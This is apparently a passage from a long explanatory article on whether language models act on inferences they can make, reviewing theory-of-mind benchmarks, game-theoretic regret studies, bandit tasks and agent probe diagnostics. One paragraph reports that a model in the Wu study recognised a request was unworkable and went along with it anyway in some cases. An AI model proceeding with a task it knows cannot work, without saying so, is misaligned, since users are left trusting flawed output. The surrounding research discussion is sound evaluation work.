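| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| PaLM 2-L | 87% | 30% | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 16% | 0.74 | −0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% | 0.48 | −0.15 |

The correction increases GPT-4's drop from 43 points to 54. It assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. That assumption fails for the two weakest models, because the correction gives them a negative share of known items, which is impossible. Something about the items drew them to a wrong option more often than chance would.

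### What the early hints showed

Zhou and colleagues then gave the models three kinds of hint. The first was that the helpful information was about an item's location. The second was the inference itself, for example that Owen would look in the cupboard. The third was a set of background assumptions, such as that the cupboard and the basket were in the same room. The first two kinds raised scores greatly, but the third made little difference.

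The location hint is the most revealing because it leaves out what anyone believes. If a model does much better with this hint, it could presumably work out Owen's belief all along but had not identified the suit's location as what mattered. The argument predicts this result.

But the hint also exposes a weakness in the test. The question "Who would benefit most from receiving helpful information?" doesn't say what the information is about. The hint makes the question precise, so part of the difficulty without it may come from vagueness. The phrase "helpful information" also suggests that somebody lacks information, which makes the item less like Tom watching Anne walk to the wrong room than the name Thinking for Doing implies. The raters' agreement shows that people can cope with the vagueness, but it doesn't show that a model that can't is failing to think about beliefs.

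Zhou and colleagues also looked for a prompt that would help without giving away the answer. Their method, Foresee and Reflect, has the model predict what each character is likely to do, name the problems the character might face, and consider whether information given now would help. It raised GPT-4's score from 50 to 71 percent, while a general instruction to reason step by step did little on these stories. Without the prediction step, GPT-4 scored 53 percent. When the researchers inserted irrelevant predictions, such as Sally going to bed, it scored 42 percent, lower than with no method.

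The prompt reveals less than the hints did, but it still tells the model to consider each person's future and the value of information, which supplies much of the right inference. So the 71 percent measures what GPT-4 could do with guidance that a person in the scene would not have. GPT-4 also scored 76 percent with this prompt, up from 31, on stories in which somebody accidentally says something hurtful and the model has to choose whom to comfort. There were only 20 of these stories, but the result suggests the method isn't limited to stories about lost objects.

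### The mouldy crisps

The stories in ToMi are all about objects that somebody moves, a pattern models had many chances to learn. Gu and colleagues wanted everyday situations instead. The March 2026 version of SimpleToM has 1,147 two-sentence stories in ten kinds of setting, including shops, hospitals and second-hand sales. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and the researchers kept only those that all three human annotators approved on every point. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", which would signal that someone's knowledge matters.

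In the example with the crisps, the can has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgement: Mary paid for the crisps, so was that reasonable?

GPT-5 answered 98.5 percent of the awareness questions correctly, 64.4 percent of the behaviour questions and 40.0 percent of the judgement questions. Each question has two options, so correcting for guessing gives scores of 0.97, 0.29 and −0.20. Most of the other large models showed the same decline, although o1-preview, an older reasoning model, reached 84.1 percent on behaviour. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent.

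Scores below 50 percent on judgement suggest a systematic mistake, in which the model judges Mary as if she had information that only the story's reader is given. One of GPT-4o's written explanations shows how this happens. In the story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, and its explanation was that the snake made safety the neighbour's main concern. When asked directly, it correctly answered that the neighbour did not know about the snake.

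SimpleToM is better evidence for the argument than the earlier test because the story stays the same and only the question changes. However, the model only predicts or judges Mary's actions. Low scores show that models often fail to use the information they have about her in these tasks, but not that a model in the shop would let her buy the crisps.

The two studies also disagree about what counts as giving the inference away. "Where will Owen look?" and "What will Mary do next?" both require predicting behaviour, but Zhou and colleagues treat the first as pointing to the inference, while Gu and colleagues treat the second as leaving the model to find it. GPT-4 scored 93 percent on the first kind, and a later version scored 63.0 percent on the second. The form of the question can't explain this difference. A question probably reveals more when the story is of a familiar type, because a model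 that has seen many Sally stories has learned what such questions are about. The argument should therefore be about what a question reveals to a particular model in a particular story, rather than assume that certain wordings always give the inference away.

### Is the model missing a cue or missing understanding?

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap. In the simplest, they reminded the model of the awareness question and its own answer before asking the behaviour or judgement question. They also told models to think step by step, sometimes adding advice to consider what each person is aware of. The table gives the percentage correct on behaviour, then on judgement.

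| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| think step by step about who is aware of what | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| reminder of the model's own answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| reminder and step-by-step advice about awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

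Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent with a reminder that added nothing to what Claude had just said. Models may therefore not lack usable understanding, as claimed. Claude may have understood the stories and needed only a cue to use that understanding. If so, the question score is the better guide to what the model understands, and the lower behaviour score reflects a prompt that failed to elicit it.

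A reminder makes the right inference available, so any remaining errors must come mostly from failing to use it. With the reminder, Claude makes few errors on behaviour, which is consistent with a missing cue. GPT-4o and Llama still get most judgement questions wrong, so a missing cue can't be their only problem. The advice to think about awareness helped them far more than the reminder did, but it also let them write out their reasoning, whereas with the reminder they had to answer with a single letter. GPT-4o scored 42.2 percent on judgement with the reminder alone, 39.2 percent with room to reason alone, and 86.7 percent when it had room to reason and was told what to think about. It seems to have needed both the room to reason and the guidance on what to consider.

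Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried to decide between the two readings. They tested three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, small by current standards, and gave them reminders, solved examples and brief extra training during the test. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew in 99.4 percent of the SimpleToM stories but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9 percent. A reminder raised this to 63.2 percent, and a reminder with extra training raised it to 69.7 percent. But when Llama saw a solved question from a closely related story instead, its behaviour score rose to 66.0 percent while its judgement score fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. It is hard to see why its judgements would get worse if the help had only let the model use an understanding it already had.

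Another of their experiments used DynToM, a benchmark in which people's beliefs and feelings change over several scenes. The researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states, and accuracy still reached only 42.2 percent for the best model and 14.5 percent for the worst. The models had the inferences but often couldn't use them to answer correctly. Saxena and colleagues conclude that a successful hint shows that the ordinary score understates what a model can achieve, but not that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. They add that a model may still have the ability when a hint fails, since the failure shows only the limits of that hint.

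### Why tests of hints need pairs of items

Claude's improvement also calls for caution because the character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the problem. The right answer to the awareness question is therefore always "no", the right action always ignores the problem, and the right judgement is always "reasonable". A model that learned only to pick the option with no mould in it would score 100 percent on behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8 percent on awareness, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 62.1 percent. The smaller model's higher score is more likely to come from a tendency to answer "no" than from a better ability to work out what shoppers know.

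Gu and colleagues leave out stories in which the character's belief is true because a correct prediction about such a story can't show whether the model reasoned from the belief or from the facts. That is right about any single story, but stories in which Mary knows about the mould would still be useful alongside the others. They would help identify a model that always gives the same answer, and show whether a reminder makes a model use what Mary knows or merely pushes it towards one option.

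Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built such pairs for a different kind of unprompted inference. They started with a question that spread on social media in February 2026: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive there to wash my car? Most models answered that the user should walk, failing to infer the unstated fact that the car has to be at the car wash. The model is giving advice here rather than acting, but it still has to infer the decisive fact by itself.

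A model that says "drive" may have noticed the fact, or it may simply favour the cautious option. To tell these apart, the researchers changed one detail so that the hidden requirement disappeared, as when the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and can walk. They wrote 100 pairs of this sort on various everyday choices and defined a model's selectivity as

*S* = P(cautious action | requirement present) − P(cautious action | requirement absent).

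A model that always gives the same answer has a selectivity of 0, and a perfect one has 1. Claude Opus 4.6 took the requirement into account in 100 percent (rounded) of the cases where it applied, but also acted as if it applied in 18 percent of the cases where it didn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.88. The human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which pairs to keep. All ten models looked better when the researchers counted only the items with the requirement.

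Hints also looked less useful when tested on the pairs. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an earlier set of questions in which the requirement always applied, but on the pairs the model's selectivity fell by 0.04. Only one of the twelve planned combinations of prompt and model showed a benefit. So a hint can seem to bring out understanding a model already had when it only makes the model more cautious. The SimpleToM results don't rule out a similar shift in Claude's default answer.

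The same problem affects part of *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026), a study outside social reasoning that gave models science questions with a fatal flaw, such as a false premise. GPT-4 recognised the flaw 88.1 percent of the time when asked whether there was one, 48.6 percent when given a hint that there might be one, and 34.9 percent when simply told to answer. Every test question was flawed, so a model that always said "yes, there is an issue" would have scored 100 percent on the direct question. Some of the gap between 88.1 and 34.9 percent may therefore come from a readiness to report a flaw when asked about one.

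A second experiment by Ahn and colleagues better supports the idea of a missing cue. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-72B on its own answers and its own diagnoses of flaws, so that it would first decide whether to check a question or answer it. After training, it recognised 67.8 percent of the flaws without any hint, up from 10.8 percent, and its score on a set of hard but sound science questions barely changed. Because the training data came from the model itself, it must already have had most of what it needed to spot the flaws.

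### Unprompted inference in newer models

Single-question studies of the car wash show how much accuracy can depend on the kind of hint. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model never answered the bare question correctly. It was right 30 percent of the time when the prompt added facts about the car, including where it was parked, and 85 percent of the time when the prompt made it state the task before answering. As with the location hint in Thinking for Doing, directing the model to the right issue helped more than supplying relevant facts.

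That success largely disappeared when the prompt was placed inside a longer one. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of prompt worked in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was used alone. Inside two longer prompts of the sort companies use in their products, it worked in none of 20 trials and in 6 of 20. One question can't establish a general rule, but the result shows that a hint's success in a short test doesn't prove the model will use the same understanding in practice.

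*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as planning how to carry water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8 percent of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent. Such failures are less common in everyday use than these figures suggest, because the researchers selected and rewrote requests until a model failed on them. When models had gone along with a request and the researchers asked them about the relevant fact outside the task, they usually knew it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to apply knowledge they already have.

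Their breakdown of the errors complicates this, however. GPT-5.5 continued without mentioning the problem in 32.4 percent of cases, which is consistent with failing to notice it. In another 21.7 percent, it recognised the problem and complied anyway. A reminder would have given the model no new information in those cases, so the argument from unprompted inference doesn't explain them.

The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a November study in which models chose actions over many steps. A common error was doing tasks in the wrong order, such as putting a mug on the table before heating it. The researchers restarted six models from the same 116 situations, with and without the advice to "consider possible dependencies among task requirements". The advice changed success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percent. General advice also had little effect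 in SimpleToM, where Gu and colleagues told models to consider everyone's mental state. In the agent study, adding a worked example about the mug raised one model's success rate from 41.7 to 58.3 percent and another's from 20.8 to 32.1, but the most successful model's fell from 89.7 to 85.3. Many attempts still failed even with this specific example, which suggests that the lack of a cue was not the agents' only problem.

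Some newer models may need less prompting in social situations. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play a repeated game in which a worker decides whether to shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Telling models to predict the employer's move before choosing raised the average payoff for all three models given the instruction, and GPT-4.1's rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points per round. GPT-5 earned 26.6 without the instruction, about as much as the human players.

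A prompt that asks for an inference can improve a model's choices even when the inference is wrong, which is a reason to interpret the improvement cautiously. DeepSeek predicted no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted worse than chance, yet both earned more when they had to make predictions. Sohail and colleagues found that players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so asking for predictions may have helped partly by making the models less predictable.

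## The argument that a correct prediction need not guide a choice

In Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, asking for a prediction raised payoffs even when the prediction was no better than a guess. Conversely, a model can predict another player's moves almost perfectly and still play as if it couldn't. Riemer and colleagues found this in open models from 2023, which led them to argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

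Questions work as tests for people because people generally act on their own predictions, but Riemer and colleagues doubt that language models are this consistent. They cite a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, in which the model gave convincing explanations that had little to do with how it had reached its answers. They also cite the FANToM paper, which found that models do badly when several types of question depend on the same reasoning.

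### Measuring predictions and choices

Riemer and colleagues therefore measure prediction and adaptation separately. They call predicting others literal theory of mind, and define a model's loss on it as the distance between the actions the model predicts and the actions its partner takes. The definition also covers predictions of beliefs and intentions, but in the experiments they use the percentage of moves that the model predicts correctly.

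For functional theory of mind, or adapting to others, the measure is regret, the reward a player loses by not playing as well as possible against this particular partner. Over *T* rounds,

regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ), for *t* = 1 to *T*,

where *r*\*ₜ is the reward that the best possible strategy earns in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is the reward the player obtains. Dividing by *T* gives the regret per round.

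Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, against an opponent who always plays rock. Paper earns 1 point every round. A player who picks at random wins, ties and loses equally often, and so earns 0 on average. The regret of random play is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 point per round.

The experiments used such opponents, which repeated one move for 100 rounds. To get a prediction, the researchers listed the earlier rounds, began a sentence reporting the current one ("the other player chose Option"), and checked which move the model gave the highest probability of coming next. They used a separate prompt with the same history to ask for the model's own move. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly predicted 96.8 percent of the opponent's moves, but its regret was 0.971. It earned about 3 points in 100 rounds, while always playing the winning move would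 have earned 100.

For comparison, Riemer and colleagues ran a simple tabular learner, a program that records which moves have worked well and tries those it has little data on. It started without the payoff table and had a regret of 0.083.

Prediction accuracy and regret are in different units, so a third measure connects them. It is the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this player has no regret when the prediction is correct. If the model wrongly predicts scissors, the player chooses rock and ties, for a regret of 1 point. If it wrongly predicts paper, the player chooses scissors and loses, for a regret of 2. When the two errors are equally common, the average regret is 1.5 points per error. Llama-2 70B's predictions were wrong 3.2 percent of the time, which gives 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048, the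 figure the researchers report. The model's actual regret was about twenty times what it would have been if it had followed its own predictions.

| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
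| Mistral Large 2 | 91.1% | 0.133 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3 70B, reasoning step by step | 39.3% | 0.911 | 0.213 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

The prompts and move names differ between some rows, so the table is better for comparing the two regrets within a row than for ranking the models. The gap was already small for Mistral Large 2, at least in this game.

### Did the models know what was coming?

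The prediction prompt is easier than it looks. After dozens of lines reporting that the other player chose rock, a model can complete the next line by continuing the pattern, as its original training prepared it to do. Llama-2 70B without chat training predicted better than the chat version but played worse. Riemer and colleagues explain this the same way, since chat training moves a model away from pure text prediction.

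When Mixtral was asked for the prediction as an ordinary question, its accuracy fell from 96.7 to 59.6 percent. With step-by-step reasoning it fell to 33.5 percent, the same as guessing. So the claim that these models knew the opponent's next move is only partly right. They could continue the record of the game correctly, but Mixtral, at least, often couldn't give the same information when asked for it.

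A better test is to put the information in the prompt and see whether the model uses it. Riemer and colleagues first gave Mixtral its own predictions, which were 92.0 percent correct in this version. Following them would have produced a regret of 0.119, but Mixtral's was 0.643. They then gave Llama-3 70B the opponent's next move. Its regret fell from 0.444 to 0.238, still nearly three times that of the tabular learner, which had to infer the move.

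Two further runs suggest why. When the prompt gave the opponent's move and the payoffs but no record of earlier rounds, Llama-3's regret rose to 1.275, worse than random play. When the prompt had the record but no payoffs, plus an instruction to maximise points, regret fell to 0.103. The moves were called J, F and B in these runs, so the model could not rely on knowing that paper beats rock. It apparently had trouble working out the best reply from the payoff table and did much better when it could see which moves had won before. This failure to use a prediction looks more like poor reasoning about payoffs than a specifically social failing.

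### Playing better than one's own predictions

The last row of the table shows the reverse of the original finding. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. Its regret of 0.074 was slightly lower than the tabular learner's, but it predicted only 63.7 percent of the moves correctly. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been about seven times as high. Llama-3 shows the same pattern when it reasons step by step.

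Riemer and colleagues call the result puzzling and wonder whether training a model to reason reduces its ability to predict. A simpler explanation is that the model didn't need a prediction. Against an opponent who never changes, a player only has to notice which move wins and repeat it.

The results against a second opponent fit this explanation. This opponent always played the move that beats the model's previous one, so repeating a winning move loses the next round. A player who sees the pattern can win every time. For example, after playing rock, the player can expect paper and play scissors. The distilled model predicted 38.6 percent of the opponent's moves, and its regret was 0.906, close to that of random play. The tabular learner predicted 93.0 percent, and its regret was 0.224.

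The distilled model did do well against at least one responsive partner, however. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. The distilled model's regret was 0.045 against a partner that copied its last choice, compared with 0.468 for the tabular learner. A player can do well against such a partner by always choosing its own favourite option, since the partner will follow, and this again takes no prediction.

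These results support measuring prediction and adaptation separately, but they also make it hard to treat either measure as a test of understanding. A model can get a high prediction score by continuing a pattern in text, and a low regret by repeating whatever has worked before. The tabular learner scores well on both without representing its opponent's beliefs or wishes. When the opponent plays rock 100 times, there are also no beliefs or wishes for a player to work out.

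Riemer and colleagues accept much of this. They define theory of mind by what an agent can do, and they say it makes no practical difference whether the agent has an explicit model of another mind. Low regret is direct evidence of theory of mind under that definition, but low regret against such simple partners is weak evidence that a model understands other people.

### Random play, advice and other objections

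One objection is that the models were playing sensibly. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players do it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. It also guarantees an average score of 0 against any opponent. Riemer and colleagues agree that equilibrium play is the right aim in a closed system of AI agents, but point out that people and many AI agents do not play optimally. Against someone who always plays rock, a player who keeps to the equilibrium can expect 0 points over 100 rounds, while one who always plays paper would earn 100.

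Results from the Battle of the Sexes are better evidence against this argument, because a player in that game has little reason to be unpredictable. When its partner always picked the same option, Mixtral correctly predicted 97.3 percent of the partner's choices. Following those predictions would have meant a regret of 0.216 points per round, but Mixtral's regret was 2.055, a gap that caution about exploitation can't explain.

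The Prisoner's Dilemma, the third game in the study, is a weaker test of whether models use their predictions. Each player either cooperates or defects. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting earns 10 points instead of 8, and against one that always defects, it earns 5 instead of 0. Defecting is best either way, so a poor score against these partners can't show that a model failed to use its prediction.

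Regret also assumes that the player is trying to maximise its points. The ordinary prompts described the payoffs but didn't tell the model to maximise its own. When Riemer and colleagues added that instruction to the run in which they told Llama-3 the opponent's move, its regret fell from 0.238 to 0.153. Some of what the test counted as a failure to adapt therefore occurred because the model hadn't been told its goal. Regret also penalises a player for not knowing things it could not have learned, which is one reason Okcu and colleagues estimate an agent's beliefs separately and check its actions against them.

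Another objection is that prediction is enough for a model that only gives advice. A manager who will decide for herself what to do needs an accurate forecast of how a customer will react. Riemer and colleagues grant this, but add that people usually find a recommended action useful too, and that a model's forecasts are a poor guide to how much freedom to act it should have. Their results support both points. Judged on rock-paper-scissors alone, the distilled DeepSeek model would be a worse forecaster than Mixtral but a much better player, so the right measure depends on what the model will be used for.

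They also consider the reply that further training would solve the problem, and agree that it would for games this simple. But companies rarely retrain a model for each user, so a model in everyday use has to adapt from the conversation alone.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

A model can also fail to act on its own reasoning when no other agent is involved. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The model faces a row of coloured buttons. Each gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, so it has to balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one so far.

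A standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each button the value

*m* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *m* is the button's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the player has pressed it, and *t* is the number of rounds. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is infinite for an untried button, so the method tries every button once before it repeats any.

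Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. They ran 64 games and compared the model's text with its choice at each step. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated value also had the highest true value. They counted the choice as optimal if the model picked that button, and as greedy if it instead picked the best of the buttons it had already tried.

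Schmied and colleagues report that the model reasoned correctly in 87 percent of cases, but that in those cases it made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time and the optimal one 21 percent. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89 percent for correct reasoning and 64 percent for greedy choices.) They call this the knowing-doing gap, an existing term for models that can describe the right course of action but don't take it.

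The definitions make the result narrower than it sounds. Once a model has tried every button, the best one it has tried is the best overall, so choosing it counts as optimal. A greedy error can therefore occur only while some button is untried, which makes every such error a failure to try something new. A model with this habit can repeat the same error for most of a game.

The paper's own example also raises a doubt about how to describe the error. Gemma2 calculated values for the blue and green buttons and correctly wrote that the untried buttons had infinite value. It then stated that green had the highest value and chose green. The scoring method counts the reasoning as correct because the listed values put an untried button first. But in this example, at least, the model drew the wrong conclusion from those values in its text before it acted, and its action followed that conclusion.

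Another result suggests that exploration was the main problem. Gemma2 27B almost matched UCB when the researchers made it try every button once at the start, so it could choose well among buttons it had information about.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns reward as a model practises a task, to train the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 on the models' own written reasoning. Regret fell for both. The smaller model tried 12 percent more of the buttons, and a bonus for pressing untried buttons during training raised the share it tried from 50 to 70 percent. This is good evidence that training improves exploration. The researchers also say that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap on the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and do not report it for the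 trained models.

*PaperGuide* (2026) compares a model before and after training, although the training was for reading scientific papers. It used a simpler, three-button version of the task. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B identified the best button in 13.7 percent of steps and then chose it in 41.6 percent of those. After training, the figures were 16.5 and 50.3 percent. The change is in the expected direction, but the model's reasoning was right so rarely that the 50.3 percent figure covers only about a sixth of its decisions.

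### What newer models do

The models in these two studies date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones no longer fail in such basic ways. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. The simpler programs followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, choosing each move based on the previous round. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat these programs more often than people did, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the program with the most complex of these rules. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, won less often as the game went on, possibly because it struggled with the growing record of past rounds.

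Sohail and colleagues also used rock-paper-scissors, with opponents that reasoned at one of three depths. GPT-5 outscored the human players at every depth. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5's scores rose, people's fell slightly, and DeepSeek's fell steeply.

Neither study asked these stronger models to predict the opponent's moves, so both measure only adaptation. Wang and colleagues tried to infer how each player predicts the opponent by searching for short computer programs that reproduce the player's choices. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks what the opponent tends to play after each previous move, while the program for people tracks only how often the opponent has played each move. Both programs also learn which moves lead to rewards. The researchers treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, which is appropriate because different methods can produce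 similar choices.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original comparison on a recent model. The model plays hide-and-seek with two places. The seeker scores by choosing the same place as the opponent, and the hider scores by choosing the other place. The opponents are programs, some of which estimate the model's next move and respond to it. The researchers can therefore look up an opponent's "belief" about the model's next move, as well as the exact probability of each of the opponent's own possible moves.

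In this game, even a player who always acts on its predictions can score differently on prediction and play. Suppose the opponent will go left with probability 0.55. A seeker who estimates 0.95 is badly wrong but still correctly goes left, while one who estimates 0.48 is nearly right but goes the wrong way. A mismatch between a model's prediction and play scores therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores its predictions.

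Training can widen the mismatch. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good choices, and its average score as seeker against one sophisticated opponent rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per 50-round match. Another version, trained to write out a strategy and a prediction as well, also played better. But its forecasts on recorded games had an average squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 a constant forecast would have had.

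GPT-5.4's difficulty was working out what the opponent believed. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs had an average squared error of 0.027, about twice the error from always giving the same answer. When Xie and colleagues replaced its reports with the true beliefs, the share of its choices that matched the best action rose from 66.7 to 96.3 percent. Shuffled beliefs did not help in the same way, so the model was responding to their content. Llama-3, by contrast, had played worse than the tabular learner even when told the opponent's exact move.

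The comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. The opponents were also far harder to predict than one that always plays rock, and a simple rule is enough to turn the opponent's belief into the right choice. Outside games, the older pattern persists. In the agent tasks of Li and colleagues, the knowing-doing gap was the largest source of error for every strong system.

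## Telling a misread situation from a bad decision

An agent's wrong action can have more than one cause, as Tom's silence could in the backpack story. If an agent has to put a clean mug on a table but carries a dirty one there, it may have misread the record of its earlier steps, or it may have known the mug was dirty and gone to the table anyway. A correct action is no easier to interpret, because an agent that takes every mug straight to the table will be right whenever the mug is clean.

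Li and colleagues had to separate misread situations from bad decisions before they could call the knowing-doing gap the largest source of error. The fast models they studied write no reasoning to inspect, so the researchers asked each model about the facts and about the action separately.

### Two kinds of question about one state

Most of the 19,663 test states come from runs in three simulators: a household, a grid world and a cooking game. The rest include states from airline and retail customer service, coding and web navigation tasks. Each state consists of a goal, the record of what the agent has done and seen, any rules that apply, and every permitted action. In some of the simulator runs, the agent acted at random a fifth of the time or issued invalid commands, so the records contain failures and detours that a model can misread.

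The model receives a state and chooses the next action. It also receives the same state with probe questions, such as whether the last action succeeded, what the agent is holding, or whether the rules permit an action. The simulator or database determines the right answers. The model answers each question without seeing its other answers, so the probes can't act as hints the way SimpleToM's reminders did.

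Li and colleagues count the model as having the facts right only if it answers every probe about the state correctly. Combining this result with the score for the action gives four possible outcomes, each of which is weaker evidence than it seems.

| Facts | Action | What the outcome does not show |
|---|---|---|
| all right | right | that the model understood everything relevant |
| all right | wrong | that the fault lies purely in the decision |
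| at least one wrong | right | that the model took a shortcut, or that the misread fact mattered |
| at least one wrong | wrong | that the misreading caused the wrong action |

The second row matters most for the knowing-doing gap. If a model answers every probe correctly and then acts wrongly, it may have decided badly, or the tester may have failed to ask about the fact that mattered.

### When the probes can support a diagnosis

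Li and colleagues give a condition for ruling out this second possibility. Let *G*(*s*) be the set of correct actions in state *s*, and let *S* be a group of states with the same goal, the same rules and the same correct answers to the probes. The probes are sufficient for that group if

⋂ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *s* in *S*.

In words, at least one action must be correct in every state that the probe answers leave open.

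In the mug task, suppose the probes cover only the agent's location and what it is holding. The correct answers are "at the counter" and "a mug" in two states that differ in whether the agent has washed the mug. The only correct action is to go to the table if it has and to the sink if it hasn't. No action is correct in both states, so the probes fail the condition. A model could answer both probes correctly without tracking whether the mug is clean, so if it then goes to the wrong place, the tester can't attribute the error to a bad decision.

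Suppose the tester adds a third probe, asking whether the mug is clean. In two states, the agent is at the counter with a clean mug. One state has two equally close tables, and going to either is correct. The other has only the first table. Going to the first table is correct in both states, so the probes pass. If a model answers all three questions correctly and then heads for the sink, the tester has good reason to conclude that it read the situation well enough but made a bad decision.

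Comparing states two at a time isn't enough. If the correct actions are {1, 2} in one state, {2, 3} in another and {1, 3} in a third, every pair of states has a correct action in common, but no action is correct in all three.

The condition applies only to the questions, so a tester can check it before running any model. A program can go through every possible state of a small simulated world, but failing to find a counterexample in real records proves little. Passing this check shows only that the facts are enough to determine a correct action, not that the model used them. Li and colleagues say their ordinary probes are not sufficient for the decision, so results on the ordinary states can suggest where errors come from but can't prove it.

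### What the models read and what they chose

Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems and used GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as a reference. The table shows the six most accurate of the 18. All figures are percentages, and those in every column but the last are shares of the 19,663 states.

| System | Facts and action right | Facts right, action wrong | Fact wrong, action right | Both wrong | Share of wrong actions with all facts right |
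|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 81 |
| Eikos-27B | 69.1 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 78 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.6 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 78 |
| Clef-27B | 66.4 | 17.0 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 76 |
| JEV | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 73 |

Between 73 and 85 percent of these systems' wrong actions followed correct answers to every probe. This share depends heavily on how often the models read correctly, so a high figure doesn't show that reading hardly matters. JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, got all the facts right in 83 percent of states. If misreading were unrelated to its choices, about 83 percent of its wrong actions would have followed correct reading. The actual share was 73 percent, because JEV chose wrongly in 38 percent of the states it misread and in 21 percent of those it read correctly. The other five systems show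 the same pattern. Li and colleagues also found that the share rises with accuracy, partly because better systems misread less and so have fewer chances to err after a misreading.

Most of JEV's errors need an explanation other than misreading, even though misreading is clearly associated with worse choices. If JEV had done as well on the states it misread as on the rest, its overall error rate would have fallen from 23.7 to 20.8 percent. The drop would be even smaller if the misread states were also harder to decide.

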